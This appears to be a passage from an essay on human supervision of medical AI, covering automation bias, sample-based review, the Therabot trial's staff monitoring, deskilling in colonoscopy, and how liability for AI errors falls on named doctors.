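Developers often propose explanations as the remedy, so that a doctor can see why the AI reached its answer. An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A radiologist can recheck a spot that the AI has marked on a scan, but checking a persuasive paragraph about a rare disease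 takes much of the work of diagnosing the patient from scratch.

However, the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Employers and software designers control all three, but most supervision laws address only accountability.

### Sampling and escalation

Reviewing a sample of cases afterwards is better for measuring a service than for protecting any particular patient. Before expanding AI Consult, Penda reviewed 100 random cases from an earlier version and found no unsafe advice. But if 3 per cent of its outputs had been unsafe, a sample of 100 would still have contained none about 5 per cent of the time. So the review couldn't rule out an unsafe rate of nearly 3 per cent, which would be almost 12,000 of the 400,000 visits Penda handles each year.

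A sample of 1,000 with no errors would have lowered that limit to about 0.3 per cent. So sampling works best for services with many similar cases, such as prescription renewals. It protects poorly against rare, fatal errors, because the sample may not contain one until after somebody has died.

In an escalation system, the software selects which cases a human reviews. Rajpurkar proposes a version in which AI reads the scans it can interpret with high confidence and clinicians read the rest. Doctors would not have to second-guess thousands of easy cases, but they also would not see the scans that the AI misreads with high confidence.

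Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, had much closer supervision. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements among the 106 people who used it.

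MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, personally monitored every message. According to *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human* (2025), staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times after the chatbot had responded inappropriately, for example by giving medical advice.

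Those 28 interventions are the best evidence that a therapy chatbot needs human monitoring. Because everyone who used Therabot was monitored, the trial can't show how much the monitoring helped, and a company can't assume its results apply to an unmonitored app. The trial also didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist.

Monitoring on this scale would be hard to sustain commercially. At the same rate, 100,000 users would need about 26,000 interventions over a similar period, and somebody would have to find the cases that needed them among all the other conversations. If software flagged 90 per cent of those cases, staff would never see the other 2,600.

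### Does supervision wear out the supervisor?

A supervisor who can no longer do the work without AI will catch a smaller share of errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these before their clinics introduced the software and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

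The study compared two three-month periods and didn't randomise anyone, so differences between the patients might explain some of the fall. A newer trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations beforehand and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but it is unclear whether the gain lasted.

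The two studies counted different growths, so they are hard to compare exactly. Still, the Polish study's best estimate was that exposure to AI cut the odds of finding an adenoma by 31 per cent. The Norwegian data make a fall of more than about 24 per cent look unlikely for experienced doctors, though a smaller one remains possible.

Some tools may even improve clinicians' own skills. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed about the same among those who couldn't. AI Consult may affect skills differently from colonoscopy software because it flagged problems in notes clinicians had already written, whereas colonoscopy software points to the polyp while the doctor is still looking. Neither kind of study covers doctors who train with AI from the start and never practise without it.

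### Blame without control

The person named as responsible for an AI may have very little power over it. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

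One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. They had made mistakes, but the panel's designers had made those mistakes likely.

The same thing could happen to a doctor whose job is to approve prescriptions. If 1,000 renewals arrive in an eight-hour day, the doctor has less than 29 seconds for each. The company will have a record of 1,000 approvals by a licensed professional, and after an injury it can point to the doctor's signature. In the final stage of Doctronic's pilot in Utah, the named doctor won't have seen most of the prescriptions.

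The main reply to Elish is that firms behave better when somebody has to answer for the result. A doctor who could lose a licence has a reason to demand test results and refuse a bad product, and a company that needs a doctor to take responsibility must offer conditions that a careful doctor will accept. An employer that must pay for its doctors' negligence also has a financial reason to give them time to check. Without a responsible professional, an injured patient could have nobody to sue except a distant developer.

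This reply works only if the firm also bears the cost of failure. Suppose a safer design costs $500,000 and would prevent injuries costing $2 million. A firm that pays for all the injuries will buy it. But if naming a responsible doctor lets the firm pass 80 per cent of that $2 million to independent doctors and their insurers, the design saves the firm only $400,000. The firm then has no financial reason to buy it, and the system is less safe as a result.

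Elish's objection is therefore strongest when a professional's responsibility replaces the firm's. California's vetoed AB 2575 would have limited one way for firms to shift responsibility, by stopping them from treating a health worker's failure to override AI as a superseding cause. If the firm is also liable, holding a named professional responsible gives the firm another reason to take care. It is still unfair to discipline a professional for an error they had no realistic chance of catching.

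### What makes supervision real

Supervisors need enough time to disagree with the AI, and they need its advice before they commit to a plan. Penda first intended to run AI Consult when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan by then and found it awkward to take back. Google's supervisors still needed about 60 per cent of the time a full consultation takes, or 12 minutes for a 20-minute consultation. A company that allows one minute for review can't rely on Google's results.

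Workload includes the number of interruptions as well as the number of patients. Early versions of AI Consult raised red alerts whenever a clinician's account of the patient's history was incomplete. Penda relaxed that rule because its clinics could not do everything the alerts required. It also saw clinicians start to ignore alerts when there were too many. If a hospital sends a nurse every minor concern, she will have less attention left for serious ones.

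Supervisors benefit most from information that lets them check the AI's answer independently. For a diagnosis, that means the patient's own words, the test results and a way to ask the patient another question. An AI's account of its own reasoning is a poor substitute for these. The tool's error rates for similar patients would also help, because a doctor needs to know how often the advice is wrong to judge how much weight to give it.

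Authority to refuse means that a clinician can reject the output, contact the patient and report a fault without being punished for the delay. Penda let clinicians disregard its alerts but ranked clinicians by how often they did so. That was reasonable because the alerts were mostly sound, but with a worse tool, ranking clinicians this way would shame those who were right to disregard alerts. An employer should therefore check whether refusals were justified before trying to reduce them.

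Regulators could test these conditions by adding known errors to a reviewer's work in a safe setting. Suppose a clinic mixes 50 wrong recommendations with 500 sound ones, and its doctors catch 30 of the errors and spoil 10 of the sound recommendations. Then *c* is 60 per cent and *f* is 2 per cent, and the clinic can compare the break-even point with the AI's error rate. Utah's benchmarks instead measure how often doctors agree with the AI. High agreement could mean that the software is accurate or that the doctors have stopped checking, and regulators could use planted errors to find out which is true.
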